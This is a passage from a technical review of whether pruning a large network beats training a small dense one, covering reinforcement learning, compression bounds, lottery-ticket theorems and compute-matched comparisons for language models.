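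Jin and colleagues' control is evidence against this as a full explanation, because on clean data the dense network did just as well without pruning. Disturbance in general could still play a role, since each jump in the learning rate also disturbs the network.

He et al. tested whether pruning leads to flat regions of the loss in networks trained on noisy labels. They took fully trained pruned networks, restored the deleted weights at zero and trained all the weights together at a very low learning rate. If pruning had led to a flat region, the networks should have stayed there. Instead, the heavily pruned networks left their solutions, began to memorise the wrong labels and ended up in sharper regions than ordinary dense networks did. This result applies to the space of all the weights, so a pruned solution could still be flat when only the surviving weights change.

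He and colleagues suggest that the distance between a network's starting and final weights matters more. On MNIST, this distance peaked at about the sparsity where test accuracy was lowest, then shrank as accuracy recovered. The match was weaker on CIFAR-100, where the networks in the second phase were less accurate than the dense network but had moved no further from their starting weights. A known flaw of the measure is that one can often change the distance in these networks without changing any prediction, by scaling up the weights of one layer and scaling down those of the next.

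### Very small training sets

A large network can also memorise correct labels when it has few examples to learn from. In *Sparse Winning Tickets are Data-Efficient Image Recognizers* (2022), Varma T, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on small parts of CIFAR-10 and searched for tickets over 16 rounds of pruning. They rewound the weights to epoch 2 after each round and reported the most accurate network. The first three rows below use the best form of data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to add variety.

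| Training data | Dense | Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 images per class | 55.1% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 images per class | 43.8% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 images per class, starting from ImageNet weights | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Satellite photographs, 50 per class | 83.4% | 87.9% |
| Skin lesions, 80 per class | 57.3% | 59.7% |

With the full dataset, by contrast, accuracy fell as sparsity rose. With the smallest datasets, a small dense network and networks with random masks also beat the large dense one, so some of the gain comes from having fewer weights. The ticket beat all of them, and Varma T and colleagues conclude that its particular connections matter too.

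The reported gains are larger than a user should expect, because Varma T and colleagues chose the best sparsity on the same 10,000 images that they used to report accuracy. With that many images, picking the best of 17 networks can't explain a 16-point lead. But someone who has only 500 labelled images has no set that large to choose with, and might pick a worse sparsity.

Second, their main tests don't include a dense network trained for longer, the control that explained pruning's gains on clean data. In 200 epochs on 500 images, a network processes only as many images as in two epochs on the full dataset. The ticket's final run was about as short, but finding its mask took many such runs, so a longer dense run might have closed part of the gap. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet helped more than pruning did and reduced the ticket's lead to 3.5 points.

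### Large gains in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns which ones lead to more reward. A value-based agent trains a network to predict the total future reward of each action. The training data change as the agent's behaviour changes, and the agent computes its training targets partly from the network's earlier predictions. The network therefore has to keep adapting throughout training.

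*In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024) applied Zhu and Gupta's gradual schedule to agents that play Atari games. Pruning ran from one fifth to four fifths of the way through training and removed 95% of the weights. Over 15 games, the pruned versions of two standard agents, DQN and Rainbow, scored close to 60% and 50% higher, respectively, than the ordinary dense versions. As the starting networks were made wider, scores fell steadily if they were left dense and rose steadily if they were pruned. The best pruned networks therefore beat the wide dense networks they came from by more than they beat the ordinary ones.

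Extra training cannot explain these gains, because the pruned and dense agents trained for the same 40 million frames of play. Tuning explains only part of them. Lowering the learning rate for wider networks improved the dense agents, but they still performed worse than the pruned ones.

Pruning did little for DQN with an older, smaller image network. It did nothing for agents limited to 100,000 steps of play, although it helped the same agents a lot when they trained for longer. With a different kind of agent, pruning clearly helped on only two of five simulated-robot tasks. A lottery ticket with the pruned network's mask did worse than both the pruned network and the dense one.

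Researchers usually test Atari agents on the same games they used for training, so these results mostly show how well training went and don't establish whether the agents would cope better with new situations. *Impoola* (2025) points out that agents overfit heavily when researchers train and test them in the same environment.

### Why large agents train badly

Networks in reinforcement learning tend to lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning as data and targets change. One symptom is a growing share of neurons that hardly respond to any input. In the four games that Obando-Ceron and colleagues examined closely, the pruned networks had fewer such neurons, smaller weights and less variable predictions. Gradients from different training examples were also less correlated, so learning from one example interfered less with what the network had learned from others.

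These are correlations. Weight decay (which keeps weights small), periodic resets of the network and a method that restarts inactive neurons each target a single symptom, and none worked as well as pruning. Inactive neurons are not always a fault. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that its agents used few neurons because their games were simple.

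Agents can get a similar benefit without training the full network. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned to make simulated bodies walk and run using networks made sparse by random masks, which were fixed before training. Dense networks got worse beyond about 17 million parameters, even with a recent design meant to make large networks trainable. At about 109 million parameters, agents with sparse networks earned up to 40% more reward than those with dense ones. High sparsity hurt networks of the default size, about 4.5 million parameters, so the masks mainly helped networks that were too large to train well. Periodic resets, which restore plasticity (the ability to keep learning), improved the large dense networks considerably but did nothing for the large sparse ones, apparently because sparsity had already prevented the loss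 of plasticity.

For agents that learn from images, Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced much of the performance loss from enlarging the network to the junction between the convolutional layers and the fully connected layers after them. The convolutional layers produce a grid of values for each channel, and in the standard design every value connects to every neuron in the first fully connected layer. Enlarging only this junction hurt performance as much as enlarging the whole network to the same size. Making only the fully connected part sparse worked better than making the whole network sparse, whether the agents used gradual pruning, RigL or a fixed random mask.

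Sokar and Castro then left the network unpruned and averaged each channel's grid into a single number before passing it to the next layer. For a ten-by-ten grid, this cuts the number of connections to that layer to a hundredth. On 20 Atari games, this did better than pruning and every other method they compared, and it needed less computation. *Impoola* independently found that averaging helps agents that learn from images, and links the benefit to the network being less sensitive to where things appear on the screen.

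Pruning's large gains on Atari therefore seem to come mostly from repairing a poor design. Sokar and Castro caution that their explanation may not extend beyond agents that learn from images. The walking and running agents in the main random-mask experiments did not learn from images and had no such junction, so their gains must have another cause. Most likely, the masks reduced loss of plasticity.

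## What has been proved about over-parameterising and then pruning?

Pruning a large model has been proved to be capable of giving lower test error than training a small one of the pruned model's size, but only for linear models. A weaker result for networks with one hidden layer concerns the training loss. Most other theorems about pruning do not compare the two approaches. When a pruned network and a small dense network fit the training data equally well, compression bounds give the small dense network the better guarantee.

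### Compression bounds and the cost of a mask

A network that fits its training data and has a short description cannot do much worse on new data. The argument takes three steps:

1. Fix a list of N networks before looking at the data. For any one of them, the chance that its error on n random training examples is more than g below its test error is at most e^(−2ng²).
2. The chance that this happens to at least one network on the list is at most N times as large.
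3. Set that chance to a small number δ and solve for g.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network on the list, including the one that training picks, then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If b bits are enough to describe any network on the list, N is at most 2^b, so ln N is at most about 0.69b.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a method for neural networks in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. Suppose a trained network f has a simpler substitute g with q weights, each limited to r values, and g's outputs stay within γ of f's on all n training examples. Then, with high probability, g's test error is at most the fraction of training examples that f fails to classify correctly by a margin greater than γ, plus a term of order √(q log r / n). This guarantee covers only g, but *Compression Implies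 Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended it to f. The limitation hardly matters for pruning, because the pruned network is the one people want to use.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied the idea to pruned networks and counted the size of the mask separately. They described a network by the positions of its surviving weights (the mask), a short list of allowed values, and an entry from that list for each surviving weight. They pruned LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights, until 1.5% of the weights remained, and stored each remaining weight in 4 bits. These values take up about 3.2 of the description's 8.1 kilobytes, so the positions must take up more than half.

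After a correction for the network's tolerance of small changes to its weights, the bound guaranteed an error below 46% on handwritten digits. For a pruned half-width MobileNet on ImageNet, it guaranteed an error below 96.5%, while the measured error was about 40%. These guarantees are loose, but earlier ones for realistic networks on ImageNet allowed any error up to 100%.

The mask matters a good deal when a pruned network is compared with a dense one of equal size. For example, a network pruned from a million weights to 100,000 might be compared with a small dense network of 100,000 weights, with 4 bits per weight and a million training examples.

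| Network | Bits for the weights | Bits for the mask | Added to the training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-dense | 400,000 | 0 | 37 points |
| Large-sparse | 400,000 | 469,000 | 55 points |

The pruned network would need a training error almost 18 points lower to get an equally good guarantee. The leads researchers have measured on ImageNet are smaller than that, so bounds of this kind do not explain them. The bounds do not contradict these measurements either, because a network with a worse guarantee can still have a lower error.

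A pruning mask adds bits only if it depends on training, as in Kumar and colleagues' count of effective parameters. Structured pruning to a predefined shape therefore adds none, since it leaves an ordinary small dense network.

Pruning is not a very good way to get a short description of a trained network. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) trained only a few thousand numbers, which a fixed random matrix converted into changes to all the weights. On CIFAR-10, the resulting description took 1.2 kilobytes and guaranteed an error below 58.2%. With pruning instead, the description took 57.8 kilobytes and gave no guarantee. They had to stop pruning after removing about half the weights because accuracy was falling.

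They also varied the network's width. Wider networks compressed by a larger factor, but their compressed size still grew slowly with width, so the network with the best guarantee had only slightly more weights than there were training images. Lotfi and colleagues list this as a limitation, since larger networks tend to generalise better in practice. Wilson, a co-author, later argued that larger networks often compress to a smaller size than small ones do. Whether they do probably depends on the compression method.

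A network that does not generalise at all can also survive a good deal of pruning. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with random labels and removed half of its weights with essentially no loss of training accuracy. Networks trained with a larger share of random labels lost accuracy faster only beyond 50% sparsity. Such a network can only be pruned so far, because it has to store the labels, but the labels for 50,000 images in ten classes take only about 20 kilobytes, and half the weights can hold far more.

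### Why a large linear model can be worth training first

Chang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Benefits of Overparameterization in Model Compression*, compare the two approaches directly. Both models are linear, and the number they predict is a weighted sum of input features plus noise. The large model fits all p features to n examples by least squares. If many sets of weights fit perfectly, it uses the one with the smallest weights, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. Pruning then keeps s of the weights. The small model has an unusual advantage, because its designer already knows which s features are the most informative and fits only those.

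The pruned model can win anyway, and the reason is easiest to see without label noise. Suppose there are 20 independent features of equal variance and 31 examples, and the final model may use ten features. A fit to all 20 features finds every weight exactly. Deleting ten weights then costs only what those ten features contributed to the answer, which we can call E. A fit to the best ten features alone has to treat the other ten as noise, so it estimates its own weights less accurately. Its expected squared error is

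E × (n − 1)/(n − s − 1) = 1.5E.

Both models use the same ten features, but the pruned one has better weights for them.

With more features than examples, even the large model cannot find the true weights. The main theorem describes what it learns instead, in the limit where p, n and s all grow in proportion. If the features are uncorrelated and one of them has variance Λ, its learned weight is

true weight × ξΛ/(1 + ξΛ) + Gaussian noise.

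Here ξ is the number that makes the average of ξΛ/(1 + ξΛ) over all features equal to n/p. The proof replaces the least-squares problem, which involves a large random matrix, with a simpler one that involves only random vectors and has the same limit. One can then calculate the test error after pruning from the distribution of the learned weights.

Under the formula, the weights of high-variance features shrink least, and this determines which approach has the lower test error. Chang and colleagues give two cases with 0.3 training examples per feature, where pruning keeps a tenth of the features. In the first, all the true weights are equal, but the important features have 25 times the variance of the others. In the second, all features have the same variance, but the important ones have true weights five times as large. The test errors below come from their formulas, assuming no label noise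 and that pruning keeps the important features, and are scaled so that the unimportant features contribute 0.90.

| Model | Important features vary more | Important features have larger weights |
|---|---|---|
| Large, all features | 0.98 | 2.38 |
| Large, then pruned | 1.19 | 2.20 |
| Small, best features only | 1.35 | 1.35 |

In the first example, the large model learns the important weights at 88% of their true size and the others at 24%. In the second, it learns every weight at 30% of its true size, so the pruned model's predictions are much too small and the small model does far better. The theorem therefore shows only that training the large model first can be better.

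The pruning rule also matters. In the first example the true weights are all equal, so magnitude pruning often keeps the wrong ones. Chang and colleagues got better results with a rule that also takes each feature's variance into account. In a linear model, this is the rule Le Cun and colleagues proposed in 1989.

None of the models in the table were retrained after pruning, and retraining them would do harm. Least squares on s features has a single solution when there are more examples than features, so retraining the pruned model gives exactly the small model. In the first example, this would raise the error from 1.19 to 1.35. Any advantage that remains after retraining must come from having picked better features. With neural networks, however, the result of retraining can depend on the starting weights.

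Retraining helps when features overlap. Suppose ten features are identical. The large model gives each a tenth of the total weight, so pruning all but two cuts the prediction to a fifth of its proper size, and retraining restores it. The neurons of a real network overlap too, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why retraining matters so much in practice.

They extended the analysis to networks with a random, fixed first layer by replacing the neurons' outputs with Gaussian features that have the same variances and correlations. They did not prove that this replacement is valid, but its predictions closely matched their simulations. With 200 training examples, models that kept 20, 40 or 80 neurons after pruning and retraining did best when they were pruned from a pool of far more than 200 neurons. Retraining did not reuse the large model's weights, so the large model helped only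 by selecting useful neurons. ResNet-20s pruned to between 28,000 and 109,000 weights also had their lowest test error when they were pruned from wide networks.

### Choosing neurons from a large pool

Ye and colleagues supported their MobileNet experiments with a theorem about one-hidden-layer networks that average their neurons' outputs. It covers the selection method from those experiments, which here adds one neuron at a time and may pick the same neuron more than once. If the large network is big enough, the squared training error after n steps is at most of order 1/n². Earlier theory for training n neurons from scratch gives a weaker bound, of order 1/n plus a small constant.

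The proof follows the accumulated error, w, which is n times the difference between the small network's outputs and the correct answers:

1. Adding a neuron adds that neuron's own error to w.
2. By assumption, weighted averages of the large network's neurons can fit the training labels exactly, even after a small shift of the labels in any direction.
3. Some neuron must then have an error that points against w, and adding it stops w from growing beyond a fixed size.
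4. The network's actual error is w/n, so its square falls like 1/n².

Ye and colleagues conclude that pruning is provably better than training a small network. The theorem does not quite establish this, because both rates are upper limits, and training from scratch could in principle do better than its limit. In their simulation, which pruned a network of 1,000 neurons, the measured losses followed the two rates. But both the theorem and the simulation concern training loss, and the key assumption is that the large network can fit slightly wrong labels as easily as right ones, so neither is much evidence about test error.

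The same guarantee holds for an untrained large network with enough random neurons, so the theorem does not show that training the large network is useful. The theorem relies on a large pool of varied neurons and a selection rule that uses the training labels and adds neurons one at a time. Ye and colleagues found simple cases in which deleting neurons from the full network, as pruning usually does, does not achieve either rate.

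### Good subnetworks in random networks

A different group of theorems leaves out training altogether. Malach and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that closely imitates any given smaller network, with no change to its weights. Pensia and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, sharply reduced the size required. To imitate a network of width n and depth l to within ε, a random network needs twice the depth and a width of order

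n × log(nl/ε).

The proof approximates each weight of the target network by adding up a subset of random weights. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, whose sums are so close together that one will almost certainly be very near any moderate value. Each extra number doubles the number of subsets and roughly halves the gaps between sums, so the number of random weights needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision. For a target with width 1,000, depth 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20.

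The theorem does not suggest that large-sparse networks beat small-dense ones. The target can be a trained small dense network, and the theorem guarantees only that the subnetwork will be almost as good. The subnetwork is also likely to have more connections than its target, since a typical subset of twenty numbers contains about ten. The target can even be a network that has memorised random labels, in which case the subnetwork would generalise just as badly.

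The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find the subnetwork, because it starts from a target network whose weights are already known. Without a known target, the search is NP-hard in the worst case, as Pensia and colleagues point out, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. Gradient-guided searches do find good subnetworks in practice. Tsayag and Lindenbaum cite one in an untrained Wide-ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, a subnetwork of a random Wide-ResNet-50 reached 88% accuracy, about five points more than one from the narrower ResNet-50 at about the same sparsity.

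The logarithm depends on removing single weights. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) proves that removing whole neurons is far less efficient. If a random hidden layer has fewer than about √d × log d / ε neurons, where d is the number of inputs, then with high probability no selection of them approximates even one target neuron to within ε/4 on all inputs. Making the approximation ten times more precise therefore raises this minimum tenfold, whereas pruning single weights needs only three or four more random numbers per weight. This is compatible with Ye and colleagues' guarantee for random neurons, because theirs covers only the outputs on a fixed set of training examples.

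*Random Sparse Lifts* begins to connect the existence of a good subnetwork to the success of training. It considers networks that have had connections removed at random, in a particular way, before training. For any target error, a large enough network of this kind, trained with infinitely small steps, will very probably reach a loss close to that target. Roughly, a huge random network contains many near-copies of any small network that solves the task. Training can combine their outputs by adjusting the last layer, and small changes to the weights cannot spoil all the copies at once. The theorem does not establish how large the network must be in practice, or whether a small dense network would do worse.

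### How many examples, and how much pruning

Other theorems take the mask as given and describe what happens when gradient descent trains the remaining weights. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Lottery Ticket Wins?*, assume that an unknown network with one hidden layer produced the labels and that a second network, the learner, must recover it. If the learner's mask keeps every connection the unknown network uses, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of weights left in the hidden layer. Pruning also enlarges the region around the correct solution in which gradient descent moves directly towards it. *Non-Convex Optimizations for Machine Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2023) notes that earlier theory mostly addressed whether a subnetwork could match the dense network, not why it might generalise better.

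This is a precise version of the old argument that fewer weights need less data. It explains how a pruned network could beat its parent, but it assumes that someone has already found a suitable mask. It also doesn't favour a wide sparse network over a small dense one, because both would have the same number of nonzero weights.

Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably*, find that removing connections at random before training helps up to a point and then does severe damage. In their model, each example contains a signal that identifies its class, concentrated in one input, and random noise spread over all d inputs. Pruning reduces the total noise that reaches a neuron. A neuron that keeps its connection to the signal still receives it at full strength, so moderate pruning improves the guarantee on test error.

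With K classes and m neurons for each class, the damage sets in when the fraction of connections kept falls to about

1 / (K × m × log d).

Suppose there are ten classes, 100 neurons per class and a million inputs. The fraction of connections kept is then about 1 in 14,000, or around 72 per neuron. The chance that any of the 1,000 neurons is still connected to the signal for its class is about 7%. But 72 noisy inputs are enough to tell the training examples apart, so gradient descent can drive the training loss to zero by memorising them, while the network does no better than guessing on new data.

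This gives a reason why a low training loss does not prove that a sparse network has kept the right connections. The threshold has little practical meaning, because it corresponds to more than 99.99% sparsity here and depends on the signal being in a single input. A mask taken from a trained network would also tend to keep the connections that carry the signal. The comparison is again between a network and its own pruned versions, and does not include a small dense network.

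*Negative Dependence as a toolbox for machine learning* (2025) compares random rules for choosing which neurons to keep, where each neuron has the same chance of surviving. It proves that the best rule on average is one that avoids picking similar neurons together, provided that the remaining neurons then get new output weights. The proof assumes that another network produced the labels and that that network's neurons respond to entirely separate directions in the input.

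### The distance from real training

Proving that pruning gives lower test error than training a small network requires an upper bound on the pruned network's error and a lower bound on the small network's. Chang and colleagues have exact formulas for both errors, which makes their result the most convincing of these. But their model has no hidden layer to train, so its features are fixed. The theory therefore can't describe how the early layers of a deep network learn the features that later layers use, or how those features may differ between wide and narrow networks.

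None of these theorems covers repeated magnitude pruning of a deep network, which produced most of the experimental results. Chang and colleagues analyse a single round of pruning. Their retraining formula assumes fresh examples, although it also predicted ordinary retraining well except near the interpolation threshold. Compression bounds apply to any pruned network, whatever the pruning method, but they do not predict how much a network can be pruned. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) makes this criticism and adds that some earlier guarantees for pruning algorithms allow, in the worst case, a "pruned" network larger than the original.

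The theorems also do not account for the extra computation needed to train the large model. Ye and colleagues compare networks with the same number of neurons, and Chang and colleagues compare models with the same number of features and examples. A proof that accounted for this computation would have to establish what the small network could have learned with the same amount. Much of the disagreement in the experiments on image networks was about this question.

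## In language models, does pruning still win when all the training is counted?

If researchers count only the text the small model trains on, a pruned language model clearly beats one trained from random weights. If they also count the parent's training, most of that advantage disappears, and the two perform about equally well at equal compute. Pruning during a single training run looks better, but only if the hardware can skip weights that are zero. Many recent models are pruned and also learn from a teacher model, but researchers rarely give the small dense network the same teacher when they test these models.

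Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, explain why language models are a stricter test of pruning than image networks. A ResNet-50 soon overfits if it trains much longer on ImageNet, so extra training does little for the dense network. A Transformer that sees new text at every step keeps improving. Small Transformers are also strong baselines, whereas a ResNet-50 scaled down to a tenth of its size is a weak one. They compare a model trained for 100,000 steps and then pruned by half with a dense model of half the size trained for 200,000 steps, plus enough extra steps to match the compute used for pruning.

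### The same text for both

Xu and colleagues came close to that comparison. They trained a model with the architecture of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens of web text, pruned it by half and retrained the remaining weights on another 50 billion tokens. For each pruned network they trained two controls from random weights, one on the same 50 billion tokens and one on all 250 billion. The pruned networks and the controls each have about 4.5 billion weights.

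They used six pruning methods, four of which are structured. Minitron-depth cuts the block of neighbouring layers whose removal harms the model least, and Minitron-width removes the channels with the weakest activations. FLAP removes channels whose inputs vary little. Sheared LLaMA learns during training which layers, heads and channels to drop. The other two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, remove single weights. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the lowest products. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to keep each layer's output nearly the same. Both have an unstructured version and a "2:4" version, which zeroes two of every four weights.

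The table from Xu and colleagues gives average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reading:

| Pruning method | Scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, 200 + 50 billion | Scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron-width | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.5% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
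| Wanda, unstructured | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

Pruning beats the shorter scratch runs every time, by 3.7 to 8.8 points. It beats the longer ones in five of eight comparisons, and all eight gaps are under two points.

Xu and colleagues conclude that sparse pruning keeps its advantage over the longer runs while structured pruning loses it, roughly the split that Liu and colleagues saw in image networks. The table supports this only loosely. Two structured methods, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, beat their 250-billion-token controls (66.5% to 65.1%, and 65.9% to 65.3%), and the sparse 2:4 version of SparseGPT loses to its control.

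The gaps are also small compared with the noise. The margins of error that Xu and colleagues give for the eight tests imply an uncertainty of about 0.4 points in each average, and about 0.6 points in the difference between two averages if their errors are independent. These figures account only for the limited number of test questions. Each network was trained only once, on one ordering of the data, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ.

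### Which control is a small dense network?

The scratch runs in the last four rows keep the parent's mask but start from new random weights, so they are not small dense networks. The lottery ticket experiments showed that it is hard to train a network this way.

Comparing large-sparse with small-dense requires looking across rows. Unstructured Wanda reached 68.1%, and a dense network with the shape of Minitron-width reached 67.5% after 250 billion tokens. Wanda's network did better on six of the eight tests. It also had lower perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles (8.37 against 8.69).

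In the same comparison across rows, FLAP's 66.5% is below the 67.5% of the Minitron-width shape, but these scores may not be comparable, because Xu and colleagues seem to have scored one test, OpenBookQA, in two different ways. The FLAP and Sheared LLaMA networks have oddly low scores on that test. Their 250-billion-token controls get about 30%, while the two Minitron controls get about 42%. For Minitron-width's control, one table gives 42.6% and another gives 31.0%, with nearly identical scores on everything else.

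Leaving that test out changes the ranking. On the other seven, FLAP's pruned network and unstructured Wanda both average 72.0%, and the dense network with Minitron-width's shape averages 71.0%. FLAP's one-point lead over that dense network comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which results varied a good deal. Wanda's lead does not depend on BoolQ, where Wanda was slightly behind. Sheared LLaMA's lead over its own control shrinks to 0.1 points.

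Minitron-width's result is doubtful for another reason. After 30 billion tokens of retraining, its pruned network scored 69.4%, with a WikiText-2 perplexity of 8.03. After 50 billion, it scored only 65.7%, with a worse perplexity of 9.01. More training should not do that much harm, and Xu and colleagues do not explain the drop. If the 50-billion-token run went wrong, width pruning may not have lost to the longer scratch run.

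### Heavier pruning

Xu and colleagues write that the advantage over the 50-billion-token controls vanishes near 81% pruning. That is true of only one of the two methods they tested at that level. The table shows the pruned network's lead in average accuracy, in percentage points:

| Share of the parent removed | Minitron-depth | Minitron-width |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.7 | +6.4 |
| 62.5% | +1.2 | +8.0 |
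| 75% | +0.7 | +5.0 |
| 81.3% | −0.2 | +5.1 |

At 81.3%, depth pruning leaves two of the parent's 32 layers, so it is not surprising that little of the parent's training survives. Width pruning keeps all 32 layers but makes each one narrower, and it still has most of its lead.

The lead also shrinks as both networks train longer. With Minitron-depth at 50% pruning, it falls from 10.9 points after 10 billion tokens to 3.7 after 50 billion and 0.8 after 500 billion. These token counts exclude the 200 billion used to train the parent. FLAP's lead is still 3.8 points after 500 billion tokens, so the lead doesn't disappear at the same rate for every method.

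### Equal text is not equal compute

A token costs more to process in a larger model. The usual estimate for training a model with N weights on D tokens is 6ND arithmetic operations:

- Parent: 6 × 8.0 billion × 200 billion ≈ 9.6 × 10²¹
- Retraining: 6 × 4.5 billion × 50 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹
- Scratch run: 6 × 4.5 billion × 250 billion ≈ 6.8 × 10²¹

Pruning therefore used about 1.1 × 10²² operations, 1.6 times as many as the longer scratch run. With the same compute, the small dense network could have trained on about 405 billion tokens.

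Xu and colleagues did not train a dense network on 405 billion tokens, but they did train dense networks on 500 billion. On the seven tests, the dense network with the Minitron-width shape scored 71.0% after 250 billion tokens and 72.7% after 500 billion. A 405-billion-token run should therefore score about 72.2%, against 72.0% for both unstructured Wanda and FLAP. The comparison is similar for Wanda when measured by perplexity. FLAP's perplexity on WikiText-2 is better than even the 500-billion-token run's (7.97 against 8.15), but its loss on held-out text from the training collection is slightly worse.

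The 6ND estimate favours the small network here, because smaller models use the hardware less efficiently. On the Google chips that Xu and colleagues used, the width-pruned network trained only 1.4 times as fast as its parent. Matching the two by time would give the small network about 330 billion tokens and an expected score of around 71.7%, which I would call a tie.

Pruning does better when someone else has already trained the parent. Xu and colleagues also used the width method to prune Meta's released 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, then retrained it on 50 billion tokens. It averaged 74.5% on the seven tests, well above a network of the same shape trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens. Meta had trained the parent on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the pruned network took far more training in total, but that hardly matters to anyone who can download the parent for free.

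### Counting the average size

Training the parent network to completion before pruning it wastes compute if nobody needs the parent. *The Journey Matters* instead studies pruning gradually during a single training run, as Zhu and Gupta did. Its main experiments used language models of 58 to 468 million weights, pruned by 20% to 80%.

The starting point for the analysis is the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a dense model's loss from its size and its training text. The new version replaces the size with N̄, the average number of active weights over the run:

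L = A/N̄^α + B/D^β + E

D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss from having too few weights, the second is the loss from having too little text, and E is the loss that no model can remove. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. For a dense model, N̄ is its size.

Suppose a network stays at full size for a quarter of its steps, shrinks steadily to 20% over the next half, and spends the last quarter at 20%. Its average size is

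N̄ = 0.25 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 60%.

According to the law, the pruned network ends with the same loss as a dense network of 60% of the full size trained on the same text. That dense network is three times as large as the finished sparse one. Both training runs need 6N̄D operations if the hardware skips the zeros, so they use the same compute.

A factor of three is probably too optimistic, because this example spends only about 8% of its compute after the network reaches its final size. *The Journey Matters* reports the best results when a quarter of the compute comes before pruning, half during it and a quarter after. Each step takes less compute once the network is smaller, so at 80% sparsity this schedule spends about a tenth of its steps at full size and half at the final size. The network's average size over training is then about 40% of its full size, so the finished network,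 at 20%, matches a dense one twice its size.

Why should the average matter, and not the final size? The argument in the paper goes like this:

1. When a model of fixed size trains, its loss falls as a power of the compute used so far, C.
2. A small extra amount of compute therefore lowers the loss by an amount proportional to C^(−α−1) times that extra compute, where α is the exponent of this power law.
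3. Each step uses compute in proportion to the number of active weights.
4. If C^(−α−1) barely changes during the run, the total fall in loss depends on the sum of the active weights over all steps, which is the average times the number of steps.

The last step is the weak point because, with the fitted exponent of 0.203, C^(−α−1) falls to about a fifth of its value between the start of pruning and the end of the run. So the evidence for the law has to come from measurements.

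Those predictions are fairly good. Over 30 runs, they missed the actual loss by 0.016 on average, and by 0.03 at 60% sparsity, where the fit was worst. For comparison, doubling the training text of one model lowered its loss by about 0.06. In a larger test, a model with 1.14 billion weights pruned to 50% sparsity scored 2.44, and a dense model of the same average size scored 2.46. (The paper labels these figures perplexity, but they look like losses.) Their average accuracies on a set of reasoning tests were 42.42% and 42.45%.

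### When should the small dense network win?

The law matches a sparse network with a larger dense one. It also gives an answer for a dense network of the sparse one's final size, which the paper does not spell out. Let n be that final size and let the pruning run have an average size of r × n. With equal compute, the small dense network can train on r times as much text. Pruning then gives the lower loss if

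(A/n^α) × (1 − r^(−α)) > (B/D^β) × (1 − r^(−β)).

The left side is what the pruned network gains by being larger on average. The right side is what the dense network gains from the extra text. Pruning wins if the target size is small for the available compute, because more text then helps less than more weights would. If the compute is modest, the small dense network wins.

Most developers train small models for much longer than would minimise training compute, because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards. Pruning suits them because it also produces a small final model. *The Journey Matters* gives the example of a model that must reach a loss of 1.89 and then process 100 trillion tokens for its users. The dense model with the lowest lifetime compute has 23.5 billion weights and uses 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The pruned model averages 28 billion weights during training, ends with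 14 billion and uses 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about 31% fewer. These figures extrapolate very far from the models used to fit the formula, which had less than half a billion weights.

Frantar and colleagues had earlier put the final sparsity into the formula instead of the average size. For sparsity S, N non-zero weights at the end, and D tokens or images, they fitted

L = (a_S(1 − S)^(b_S) + c_S) × (1/N)^(b_N) + (a_D/D)^(b_D) + c.

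The a, b and c terms are again constants, fitted to 112 runs of Transformers on images and 48 on text, pruned with Zhu and Gupta's gradual schedule. In this formula, sparsity acts like a multiplier on network size. For example, a text model at 75% sparsity performs like a dense one with 2.16 times as many non-zero weights, if both see the same data.

The two formulas can be checked against each other, since Frantar and colleagues' schedule also has an average size:

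| Final sparsity | Average size ÷ final size | Size of the equivalent dense text model ÷ final size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.38 | 1.59 |
| 75% | 2.13 | 2.16 |
| 87.5% | 3.63 | 2.63 |

If only the average mattered, the last two columns would agree, as they do at 75%. At 87.5%, the average predicts a far better result than the network achieved, probably because this schedule leaves only about 7% of the compute for the network at its final size. The worked example above has the same flaw, and Frantar and colleagues' figures suggest a factor of about 2.3 for it instead of three.

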